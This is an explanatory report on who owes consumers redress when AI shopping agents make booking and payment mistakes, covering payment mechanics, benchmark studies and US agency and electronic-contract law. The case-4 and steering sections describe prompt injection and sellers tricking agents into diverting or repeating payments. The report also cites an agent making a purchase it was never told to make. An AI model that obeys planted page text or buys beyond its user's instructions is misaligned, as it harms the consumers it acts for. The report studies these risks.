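# Redress for consumers when AI agents make mistakes in purchases, bookings and payments

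## How AI agents buy for people, and the kinds of mistake they make

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person. Shopping agents search for a product or a booking, choose one, order it and pay. In the fall of 2025, bankers, technologists and consumer advocates who met to discuss the subject largely agreed that companies had deployed few such tools, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for US retail banks. A year later, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all offer a shopping agent.

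Sometimes an agent buys the wrong thing, and the consumer wants redress, which means getting the money back or the right thing instead. Redress might come from the shop, the bank that issued the card, or the company that runs the agent. If none of them will pay, a court may order one of them to. Who has to pay depends on who made the mistake and how far the purchase had got.

In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person with the power to bind another person, the principal. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in this sense.

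### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a consumer asks an AI agent for a refundable hotel room in Portland for at most $300. The request goes to the agent provider, the company that runs the agent and offers it to consumers. The agent searches booking sites and hotels' own pages, reads prices and cancellation terms, and chooses a room. The process can take seconds or weeks. In ordinary online shopping, a person logs in, proves who they are and checks out in one sitting, but an agent can spread search, selection and payment over time, as PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* describes. Prices and terms can change between these steps.

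At checkout the agent enters the guest's name, the dates and a payment method. The legal seller, called the merchant of record, may be the hotel or a booking site, and it is responsible for refunds and disputed payments. Consumers often don't know which one it is until they need a refund or want to dispute a payment.

Newer systems keep the card number away from the agent, which pays with a payment token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions. The token in a protocol from Stripe and OpenAI works for one merchant and one basket total, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons. Visa's developer documentation describes stricter requirements. The agent provider must register with Visa, tie the consumer's passkey (a login credential stored on a device) to that device, and send Visa the purchase instruction that the consumer approved.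 Visa checks the agent's digital signature before it hands over the payment credentials.

Many agents use no such system and work inside the consumer's own accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal AI agents working in their customers' bank accounts.

The next step is authorisation. The merchant sends the payment request to its acquirer, the bank or processor that takes card payments for it. The acquirer passes the request through the card network (such as Visa or Mastercard) to the issuer, the bank or company that gave the consumer the card, and the issuer approves or declines it. For online payments, the issuer may first run a check called 3-D Secure, which assesses up to 150 pieces of data about the device, browser, location and buyer's behaviour. FBT Gibbons explain that agents do badly in this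 check because their requests come from a data centre, with no typing or on-screen movement. The issuer's system therefore requires proof that a human is present, such as a code sent by text message. Because the agent cannot receive the code, some legitimate purchases time out.

"Authorisation" has two easily confused meanings in this field. The issuer authorises a payment when it approves the charge, while the consumer authorises a payment by giving someone permission to make it. A charge that the issuer approved can still be legally unauthorised if it was made without the authority that the relevant law requires. The test for that authority differs from one law to another.

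The issuer's approval only reserves the money. The merchant then collects it through a second step called capture, after which the funds move from the issuer to the acquirer and on to the merchant in a process called settlement. Hotels often capture payment for a non-refundable rate immediately but wait until the guest arrives to capture payment for a flexible one. Before capture, the merchant can release the hold and the charge disappears. After capture, the consumer needs a refund from the merchant or a chargeback, which is the reversal of a card payment through the card network after the cardholder disputes it.

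Delivery comes last, and for a hotel room it may not happen until check-in, months later. A consumer can easily discover the mistake long after everyone has been paid.

All this assumes that the consumer pays by card. The Consumer Bankers Association compares the alternatives and finds that they can be much harder to reverse. US bank-to-bank transfers give limited rights to reverse a payment, and buy-now-pay-later plans vary. Payments through x402, a protocol that Coinbase developed so that software can pay over the web in stablecoins (digital tokens usually pegged to the dollar), settle instantly and have no chargeback. An agent that picks the cheapest way to pay may give up the consumer's protection without the consumer noticing.

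### What each party can see

| Party | Part in the booking | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Gives the instruction and bears the charge | The instruction, any approval screen, the confirmation, the card statement |
| Agent provider | Runs the AI agent | The instruction, the pages the agent read, the room it chose |
| Merchant | Sells the room | The order, the guest's name, the card or token, the true terms of the room |
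| Acquirer | Takes the payment for the merchant | The merchant, the amount, the card or token |
| Card network | Carries the payment messages and runs chargebacks | The payment and the card behind the token; in Visa's agent system, also the approved instruction |
| Issuer | Approves the charge and bills the consumer | The account's history, the merchant, the amount, signals about the device |

The consumer and the agent provider know what the consumer asked for, and the merchant knows what it sold. The issuer is often the first to hear the complaint but ordinarily knows neither. For a hotel booking, its records show only the hotel, the sum and the date. Digitally signed records of what the consumer allowed, called signed mandates, are one attempt to supply the missing information.

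When a US cardholder reports an unauthorised charge, the issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The issuer can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the acquirer, and the acquirer can pass it to the merchant, unless the merchant can produce enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment. A merchant that dealt only with software may have little such evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such merchants to block agents, and some already do.

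### Agents that ask first and agents that buy alone

Some agents stop before paying to show the consumer what they are about to buy. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

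Other agents buy on their own, within limits the consumer set earlier. The Consumer Bankers Association reserves the term "agentic payments" for these purchases and describes the consumer's permission as "prospective and conditional". Amazon has had a simple version for about a year. Reporters at the Utah broadcaster KSL tested a tool that watched a product's price and bought it when the price fell far enough (*Your AI can shop for you*). Banks are testing more general agents. In a test by Banco Santander and Visa, an agent bought a book and the payment settled with no manual input from the consumer, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*. OpenAI plans something similar and expects users to pre-approve purchases by spending limit, category or time period, according to Steele (2026), *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

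An approval screen gives the consumer a last chance to catch an error, but it also makes it harder for them to argue afterwards that they never agreed to the purchase.

Purchases that an agent makes alone also don't fit well into the card networks' payment categories. Card networks distinguish payments that the cardholder takes part in and initiates at the time from payments that the merchant initiates later under an earlier permission, as with a subscription. When an agent picks a hotel on its own, the first category doesn't fit because the consumer is absent. The second doesn't fit either if the consumer has never dealt with that hotel, because there is no earlier permission. FBT Gibbons found no network rule that creates a separate class for such a payment, although Visa's rules have contained express provisions on agent transactions since April 2026. Mastercard's public transaction rules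 don't mention agents.

Not many people are affected so far. Stripe, a payment processor whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to consumers' money, recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed in the same period of 2025. People are more willing to let AI help them shop than to let it pay. According to survey figures in Wahba (2026), *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but 23% trust it to handle transactions. Only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously, according to Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent*.

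Merchants are also divided over whether to accept agents. Amazon moved to block Meta's agent, Muse, almost as soon as it appeared, and in November United Airlines announced restrictions on agents that reach its systems directly or through travel agencies, as Steele also reports. Agents that book travel therefore work both on sites whose owners accept them and on sites whose owners don't want them there.

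### The four booking cases

The request for a refundable room in Portland at $300 or less can go wrong in at least four ways.

- Case 1, limits broken: the agent books a non-refundable room for $360.
- Case 2, vague instruction misread: the agent books a refundable room for $280 in Portland, Maine. The consumer meant Portland, Oregon.
- Case 3, false listing: the agent books a room that the hotel listed as refundable. The listing was false.
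- Case 4, agent hijacked: hidden text on a web page, or a thief in the consumer's account, makes the agent book a room that the consumer never wanted.

In case 1 the consumer gave clear instructions and the agent broke two limits, one on price and one on refundability. The hotel did nothing wrong and had no way to notice the mistake, since it received an ordinary order at its advertised price. The agent provider could have caught the price error with one line of code comparing $360 with $300. The payment system could have caught it too. According to FBT Gibbons, under Visa's protocol for agents, a purchase beyond the consumer's set parameters fails before the issuer authorises it. But a spending cap doesn't check refundability, so a non-refundable room at $290 would have gone through.

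Case 2 is harder because the agent kept to every limit the consumer set. The consumer left out the state and the agent didn't ask, so both seem to have contributed to the mistake. If the agent had other clues, such as a flight to Oregon in the consumer's calendar, its provider was in the better position to notice. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between asking too little, which leads to costly mistakes, and asking too much, which makes the assistant inconvenient. This kind of error is awkward for the consumer to dispute. FBT Gibbons conclude that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, the payment may well count as authorised under current US rules for electronic transfers. KSL reports that several large banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, have warned that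 consumers may have to pay charges that result from a misunderstood instruction.

Cases 1 and 2 can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a consumer sets a $300 limit and the agent books a room that costs $285 before tax and $325 after. It is unclear whether the agent broke the limit, because the consumer never said whether it included tax or applied per night.

In case 3 the hotel is at fault, and the agent and the consumer both did what they should. The same listing would have misled a person booking by hand. Records of the agent's conduct will show no error, and the consumer learns the truth only when trying to cancel. The agent might have noticed the problem if the hotel's full terms contradicted the listing. If a booking site wrote the false line, the site may be at fault, and it then matters whether the site or the hotel is the merchant of record.

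Case 4 involves an outside wrongdoer and has two versions, which look alike on a card statement. In the first, known as prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page that the AI model treats as an instruction. The consumer's own agent then makes the booking, using access the consumer gave it. In the second, a thief logs in and gives the agent orders. Either attacker can stay within the $300 limit. The merchant can rarely tell that an attacker is involved. Aaron Painter, head of the identity company Nametag, points out in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that many shops never check identity again after the first login, so an intruder looks like the customer. The agent provider might spot the planted text or the strange login, and the card issuer might spot unusual spending.

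Many disappointments fit none of the four cases. Davis Wright Tremaine imagine an agent that books a trip to Miami with too many connections or flight times the traveller dislikes. If the traveller never mentioned connections or times, it is doubtful that the agent made a mistake.

### What counts as redress

Redress can take four forms, and a consumer may need more than one. A refund returns the price. In case 1 that could mean the whole $360, or only the $60 over the limit if the consumer keeps the room. In case 2 the room in Maine is refundable, so a consumer who notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline gets $280 back without proving that anyone was at fault. After the deadline, the same mistake may cost the full $280.

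Replacement means supplying what the consumer originally asked for, here a refundable room in Portland, Oregon, within the budget. Compensation for further loss covers what the mistake cost beyond the price. If the consumer finds out on the day of travel that the booked room is in Maine and pays $420 for the last room in Oregon, reversing the $280 card payment still leaves them $120 over the original limit.

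The last form of redress is correcting the fault. The hotel takes down the false listing, or the agent provider locks out the thief or changes the agent so that it asks which Portland the consumer means. The consumer gets no money from a correction, but without one the agent may book Portland, Maine again by mistake.

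## What experiments and reported cases show about agents' buying errors

Researchers have tested AI agents on thousands of shopping tasks, mostly in simulated shops, and have measured four kinds of fault. An agent can break a limit the consumer stated, choose poorly within those limits, favour an item because of its place on the page or its label, or be steered by a seller or an attacker. Results differ a lot between models, and many of the models tested in 2025 now have newer versions.

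### Breaking a stated limit

Current models seldom break a simple price limit. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store that showed eight products at a time. They told each model to stay within a budget, or to buy a particular colour or brand, and ran 50 trials for each task and product category. Older models made mistakes, but the newest ones they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost never did.

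Spending limits are harder to keep when the agent has to work out the final price. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Chinese retailer JD.com, gave 11 models 291 tasks in a simulated store. In each task, the agent had to choose several items that belong together, such as a phone and its accessories, and select from five or six coupons. The budget applied to the total after coupons and delivery fees. When the request set a maximum, 85% of the agents' answers met it. Across all the ways of wording a budget, GPT-5.5 kept to it in 86.3% of tasks with its reasoning mode on and 61.9% with it off. An agent booking a hotel room faces the same kind of problem when the price exceeds the limit only after tax.

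Long requests also increase the risk of error. The agents in Li and colleagues' test missed any single requirement about 5% to 7% of the time, but the average request had more than ten requirements. An agent that misses each requirement 5% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the test, agents met every requirement in 55% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and its settings.

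Agents that bargain show a different pattern, sometimes agreeing to pay more than the consumer's budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Buyer agents using GPT-4o mini accepted a price above budget in 0.36% of cases, and those using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so in 11.76%. Models went over budget only when the budget was below the list price.

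The most recent test, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), gave 12 models 80 tasks in which they used real money to buy data from simulated sellers, paying in stablecoins through the x402 payment protocol. In the 27 tasks where the main difficulty was a tight budget, 304 of 324 runs succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Each task involved only a few cents, and each model tried each task once. Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which also runs the gateway that connected the models to the test.

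Agents can also overspend on their own research. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) charged agents for the tools they used to answer questions. On one group of tasks, Sonnet agents exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini agents 99% of the time, continuing to explore after the money had run out. This matters for consumers whose agents pay for searches as well as goods.

For case 1, the evidence suggests that a leading model would rarely book a $360 room when the consumer's limit was $300 and the page showed the full price. It could more easily miss the requirement that the room be refundable, especially if that requirement was one item in a long list.

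### Choosing poorly within the limits

Allouah and colleagues also gave models sets of products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o missed the cheapest item 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63%. Newer models did better, though GPT-4.1 still missed small discounts about 9% of the time. When one product was instead rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. Such mistakes cost a consumer little, and the models made fewer of them as the differences grew.

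A costlier error is to stop comparing offers too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which consumers' agents messaged agents for restaurants and building contractors. Depending on the model and the market, consumers' agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers most, took the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors.

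Agents made worse purchases when they had more search results to choose from. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as the value of the order to the consumer minus the price, and an order missing even one required item or amenity had no value. When they raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer.

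Giving an agent a large budget can also raise the price. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents with large budgets bargained less, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. A consumer who sets a high limit as a safety margin may therefore spend part of that margin, at least where prices are negotiable.

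Case 2, the booking in the wrong Portland, is harder to test because most experiments need a request with a checkable right answer, and a vague request may not have one. Li and colleagues came closest to testing one when they gave agents a budget of "around" a certain sum. They first asked 35 people what they would accept as "around" a price, and the typical answers ran from 17% below to 13% above. They then allowed agents 15% either way, or slightly more after rounding. 49% of the agents' answers fell within the range, and 36% fell below it. The agents often treated a target as a maximum, which could leave a consumer with a worse product than they wanted.

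### Bias from position and labels

A product's position on the page can affect whether an agent buys it. Allouah and colleagues randomly shuffled products, prices, ratings and badges 500 times for each of eight categories. All three models they studied in detail chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose from most. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to be chosen. Telling the models to ignore position did little to help.

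An "Overall Pick" badge also made models more likely to choose a product. If a model would otherwise choose the product 10% of the time, the badge raised that to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered a product's chances.

Allouah and colleagues used a statistical model of choice to convert these effects into price differences. In that model, a product's appeal to Claude Sonnet 4 rises by 1.060 with the badge and falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of its price. A seller with the badge could therefore charge about 92% more (e^(1.060/1.623) ≈ 1.92) and remain just as attractive to the agent. The badge may contain real information about quality, but probably not enough to justify that increase.

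The name of the website also affects what agents choose. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, on web searches for products, accommodation and academic papers. The study used 4,822 requests, 786 of them for accommodation, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, even when the listings met the same requirements.

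Song and colleagues then compared pairs of items in which only one met a particular requirement. When the worse match came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents that picked only one of the two picked the worse match a median of 68% of the time across models and types of search. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed, and 19% between two sites that the model neither favoured nor avoided. If the missing requirement is a refundable rate, this bias leads to case 1.

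Agents favour some sites partly because of their names. They chose the same listing more often when the researchers put a favoured site's name on it. Hiding the names weakened the preference, as did supplying information that the listings lacked.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) raise a worry they call the agentic loyalty problem. In their hypothetical example, an agent finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 elsewhere because the agent provider has a deal with the seller. Song and colleagues' agents favoured certain sites even without such deals, so a consumer who suspects a hidden commission would need more evidence than a pattern of odd choices.

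### Steering by sellers and attackers

Ordinary sales language can change which product an agent chooses. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran 113,472 trials with seven models, many of them older ones such as GPT-4o. They showed a model two equivalent products, one with an extra sentence of sales wording, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The strongest wording offset a price increase of 21.4%, or about $60 on a $280 hotel room. Some sales claims are true and useful, so an agent influenced by them isn't always making a mistake. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar general finding in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, where they call agents "strongly biased choosers".

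Bansal and colleagues tested agents against deception, including invented awards, similar to the false listing in case 3, and text written to look like instructions to the agent, similar to the prompt injection in case 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to manipulate, and planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

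Current models still differ greatly. Chen and colleagues' tests of 12 models included 26 tasks with dishonest sellers or other traps. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

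A consumer who knows only which company made the model therefore knows little about how well it resists fraud. Agent providers may choose weaker models because they cost less. On a separate set of research questions, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna cost about $0.015 per question, compared with $2.20 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Agents show similar weaknesses when they buy for businesses. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run simulated online businesses, and all of them bought some stock from fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4.0% of its contacts with such suppliers, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so after 31.7%. The amounts lost varied widely between runs because they depended on a few orders.

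None of these experiments covers the other version of case 4, in which a thief logs in to the consumer's account and gives the agent instructions, which it may follow without error.

### Reported cases and missing figures

In the best-known real case, from February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a dozen eggs that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who was testing it, hadn't told it to buy. The eggs cost $31.43 after taxes and fees, according to Riedl and Desai, who use the case to discuss what authority an agent has rather than how Fowler could recover the money. Eggs were scarce because of bird flu, and they point out that an agent sent to buy groceries would have had trouble judging whether to pay the higher price or go without.

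In two other cases the seller's software made the mistake. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a New York Times story from April 2026 about a business owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, which the owner honoured. In both cases the customer could seek redress from the business that ran the software, but when the consumer's own agent makes the mistake, the seller may have done nothing wrong.

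A few anecdotes can't show how common such errors are, and no card network, issuer or agent provider appears to publish the rate at which consumers dispute agents' purchases. That rate is hard to measure, partly because shops and banks often can't tell which orders came from agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of prominent AI agents, found that most of the agents don't disclose by default to users or outsiders that they are AI. Visa could in principle count disputes over purchases by agents registered in its system, but the count would exclude agents that use a consumer's ordinary card and login.

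Even a complete count of disputes would miss many errors, because consumers do not dispute errors they never notice, such as an agent passing over a cheaper room.

In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

Surveys measure how consumers feel about agents rather than how well agents perform. The low figure for consumers willing to let an agent buy on its own comes from Mastercard, which has a commercial interest in how agents pay. Desai and Riedl cite the consulting firm McKinsey's claim that close to 55% of consumers use generative AI to shop, but people can use AI to compare products without letting it pay.

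Most of the experiments test a model in a simple set-up, while a commercial agent may cap spending or ask for confirmation before it pays, which should reduce errors. Errors could be more common in live shops, where prices change and important terms may be several pages deep. The results also become outdated quickly. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top when Google replaced the preview version with the official release.

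### Whether existing e-commerce practice is enough

Desai and Riedl argue that existing technical and legal controls, together with continued improvements in how developers train models, can make AI agents meet society's demands. Much of their argument is based on APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software accepts requests from another's, because an API limits what an outside program can do. They consider such technical controls arguably stronger than the legal penalties used to discipline human agents.

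The experiments support part of this argument. Of the 175 failed payment runs in Chen and colleagues' test, 110 failed mainly because the agent paid twice or paid more than the list price. Simple software could prevent both errors by checking the agent's receipts and the seller's price list before each payment. The payment system didn't prevent them, because a second payment for the same data is still valid. An API can reject a request that the shop doesn't allow, but it can't enforce an instruction that the shop never received, such as the limits in case 1.

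Poor choices are harder to prevent with fixed rules. A spending cap can't detect that the consumer meant Oregon, or that the agent chose a worse room because it came from a familiar website. Desai and Riedl themselves want developers to go beyond current practice by training agents to be loyal to the user. They also want agents to explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes. Existing practice works best where someone has turned the consumer's instruction into a rule that software can check before payment. A rule about refunds also requires the hotel to publish accurate cancellation terms that software can read.

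## Whether the consumer is bound by what the agent bought

A consumer whose AI agent made a mistaken hotel booking may want to argue that there was never a contract with the hotel. If a court agreed, the hotel would have to return the money, whatever its cancellation terms. If the contract stands, the consumer must cancel under those terms, dispute the card payment or claim against the agent provider. US payment statutes have their own tests of authority, so a consumer who is bound by the contract can still succeed in disputing the charge.

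Courts have long dealt with a similar problem, in which a person sent to buy something for someone else buys the wrong thing. The rules they developed are called the law of agency.

### When a person does the buying

Suppose the consumer asks a human assistant to book the refundable room in Portland for at most $300. Legally, the assistant is an agent and the consumer is the principal. US courts often apply the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which summarizes the case law. Its main tests appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under these tests, the booking binds the consumer if the assistant had actual or apparent authority, or if the consumer later ratified the booking.

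Actual authority is power that the principal, here the consumer, gave the assistant. The assistant has it if, when booking, it "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that the consumer wants the booking. Manifestations are what the consumer said or did, so the consumer's private meaning doesn't count. An assistant who hears "Portland" and reasonably takes it to mean Maine therefore has actual authority to book there.

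Authority can also be implied, because nobody spells out every detail. Riedl and Desai give the example of an assistant who must get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100, and finds that the US Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. Choosing UPS is probably within the assistant's authority if the Postal Service has been unreliable lately. Spending $150 is probably not, and the assistant would then owe the principal the extra $50.

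Apparent authority requires the hotel to reasonably believe that the assistant has authority, and that belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, notes that actual authority also requires a reasonable belief, but on the assistant's part. Suppose the consumer told the hotel that the assistant handles all bookings, but privately set a limit of $300. The hotel can hold the consumer to a $360 room because it had no way of knowing about the limit. The assistant's own assurance that it had authority would not be enough, because it doesn't come from the consumer.

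The American Law Institute has a similar rule for an assistant who never reveals that there is a principal. The principal can't rely on private instructions that reduce the assistant's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have assumed. If neither kind of authority exists, the booking doesn't bind the consumer. Trans-Lex, a database of international commercial law, records the same general rule.

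The consumer can still adopt the booking later, which is called ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The law then treats the act as if the assistant had actual authority from the start. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes ratification as a unilateral expression of assent, so the hotel doesn't have to agree to it. The consumer's conduct can be enough, such as sleeping in the room or keeping goods after learning that the assistant shouldn't have bought them.

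Under the Restatement, ratification generally doesn't bind a consumer who didn't know the important facts, such as one who checks in without knowing the price. Ratification must also cover the whole transaction, so the consumer can't keep the $360 room and tell the hotel that only $300 of the price is binding. The consumer would have to recover the other $60 from the assistant. This may be possible even after staying in the room, because ratifying a purchase to avoid a loss doesn't release the assistant who caused the problem.

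An assistant who exceeds the instruction breaks a duty to the consumer. A legal agent must act only within actual authority, follow lawful instructions and be loyal to the principal. Taking a commission from the hotel without the consumer's consent would break the duty of loyalty. The assistant may also be liable to the hotel, because a person who purports to make a contract for someone else implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If the consumer escapes the contract because the assistant lacked that power, the hotel can generally claim its lost profit from the assistant. The assistant can therefore end up bearing the loss whether or not the consumer is bound.

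### Why software is not an agent in law

This arrangement fails when the assistant is software, because software can't be sued. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent in law "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency and business organisations, concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent in law even when it serves as an intermediary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model has no legal personality and can't consent to anything. It can't owe a duty of loyalty either, so that duty has to fall on a person or company.

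*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an "apparent consensus" on this point but also cites scholars who would treat AI agents as "constructive agents", to which courts would apply agency rules by analogy. Kolt suggests that the case for this may grow stronger as systems become more autonomous. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, instead expects agency law to stop being useful when a system is too fast, autonomous and opaque. Desai and Riedl also oppose applying agency law directly, and use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent.

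If the software isn't an agent in law, there are two main ways to describe what happened. The simpler is to treat the AI agent as the consumer's tool, so that the consumer placed the order, much as if they had clicked the button themselves. Authority isn't an issue, because a person doesn't need authority to act for themselves. A consumer who wants to escape the contract has to argue that they made a mistake, which is usually harder than arguing that someone else exceeded their authority.

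The alternative is to treat the agent provider as the consumer's agent in law. A company is a legal person, can consent to act for someone and usually has money to pay a claim. The consumer could then argue that the provider exceeded its authority by booking the $360 room. The provider would owe the consumer loyalty as well as obedience, which would matter if it favoured hotels that paid it.

A provider can deny that it agreed to act on the consumer's behalf and under the consumer's control, arguing that it only supplies software, as the maker of a web browser does. The consumer can reply that the provider received the instruction, ran the agent on its own servers, paid with the consumer's token and would have stopped on request. That role looks more like a travel agency's than a browser maker's. Terms of service that deny any agency relationship would help the provider but wouldn't settle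 the matter, since US courts look at the actual relationship as well as its label. The consumer's argument is weakest when the consumer installs and runs the software at home.

Ratification is also less straightforward with software. In the case the American Law Institute describes, a US appeals court held that a company couldn't ratify a text message because the sender wasn't its legal agent and didn't claim to be. An AI agent that fills in the consumer's name at checkout doesn't claim to be anyone's legal agent. But this argument against ratification probably won't help a consumer who keeps the goods, because a court can treat keeping them as acceptance under ordinary contract law.

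### The US electronic contracting statutes

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that covers contracts made by software. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) counts 49 adoptions. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but its official comments treat such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

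Section 14 allows software to form a contract with a person or with other software, even if nobody was aware of what the software did or reviewed the terms, so a consumer can't escape a booking merely because no human saw it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was "the act of the person". The comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent. A merchant can prove that an order was the customer's act in any manner, for example by showing that a reliable login check identified the customer.

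The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, has a similar rule in section 101(h). A contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no test for when an action is attributable, so a consumer could argue that a hijacked agent's order isn't attributable to them.

UETA's section 10 looks more promising, because it lets an individual undo some errors. Suppose a person booking on a hotel's website types 11 rooms instead of one, and the site takes the order without giving them a chance to check it. The person can undo the order if they promptly tell the hotel about the error, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and haven't used or benefited from it. They don't have this right if the site offered a review page. The hotel can't remove the right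 in its terms and conditions.

The section covers an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". In the example, the individual is the guest and the other person is the hotel. When the guest's own AI agent booked a $360 room, the guest made no error and the hotel's software worked correctly. The hotel probably also offered a review page, which the AI agent clicked through.

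A consumer could make the argument differently in case 2, the booking in the wrong Portland. The consumer made an error by leaving out the state, and made it while dealing with software belonging to another company, the agent provider. But the section would then undo the consumer's instruction to the provider, which the hotel never received. It is not clear from the section why the hotel should lose its booking as a result.

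Another part of section 10 may become more useful. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that agents carry a verifiable record of what the user allowed, and compares this record to such a procedure. Suppose a hotel has agreed to check these records but accepts a $360 booking from an agent whose record sets a $300 limit. The consumer would have an argument under section 10, although the hotel could answer that the section is about errors in transmission and that it received exactly what the agent sent.

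When section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake governs. US courts seldom release a party from a contract because of a mistake that party alone made. They may do so if the mistake was basic and the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Neither exception is likely to help in case 1, where the hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake.

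### Two cases about software that went wrong

The leading judgment on mistakes by trading software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its market price data. Quoine's software then closed out some customers' positions by trading with B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's program had offered that rate because its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for when market data was missing. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

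The court held, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Quoine argued that they were void because the customers on the other side had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The programs couldn't know anything, so the majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that anyone accepting the extreme price would be making a mistake, and whether he meant to exploit it. They found that he did not. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

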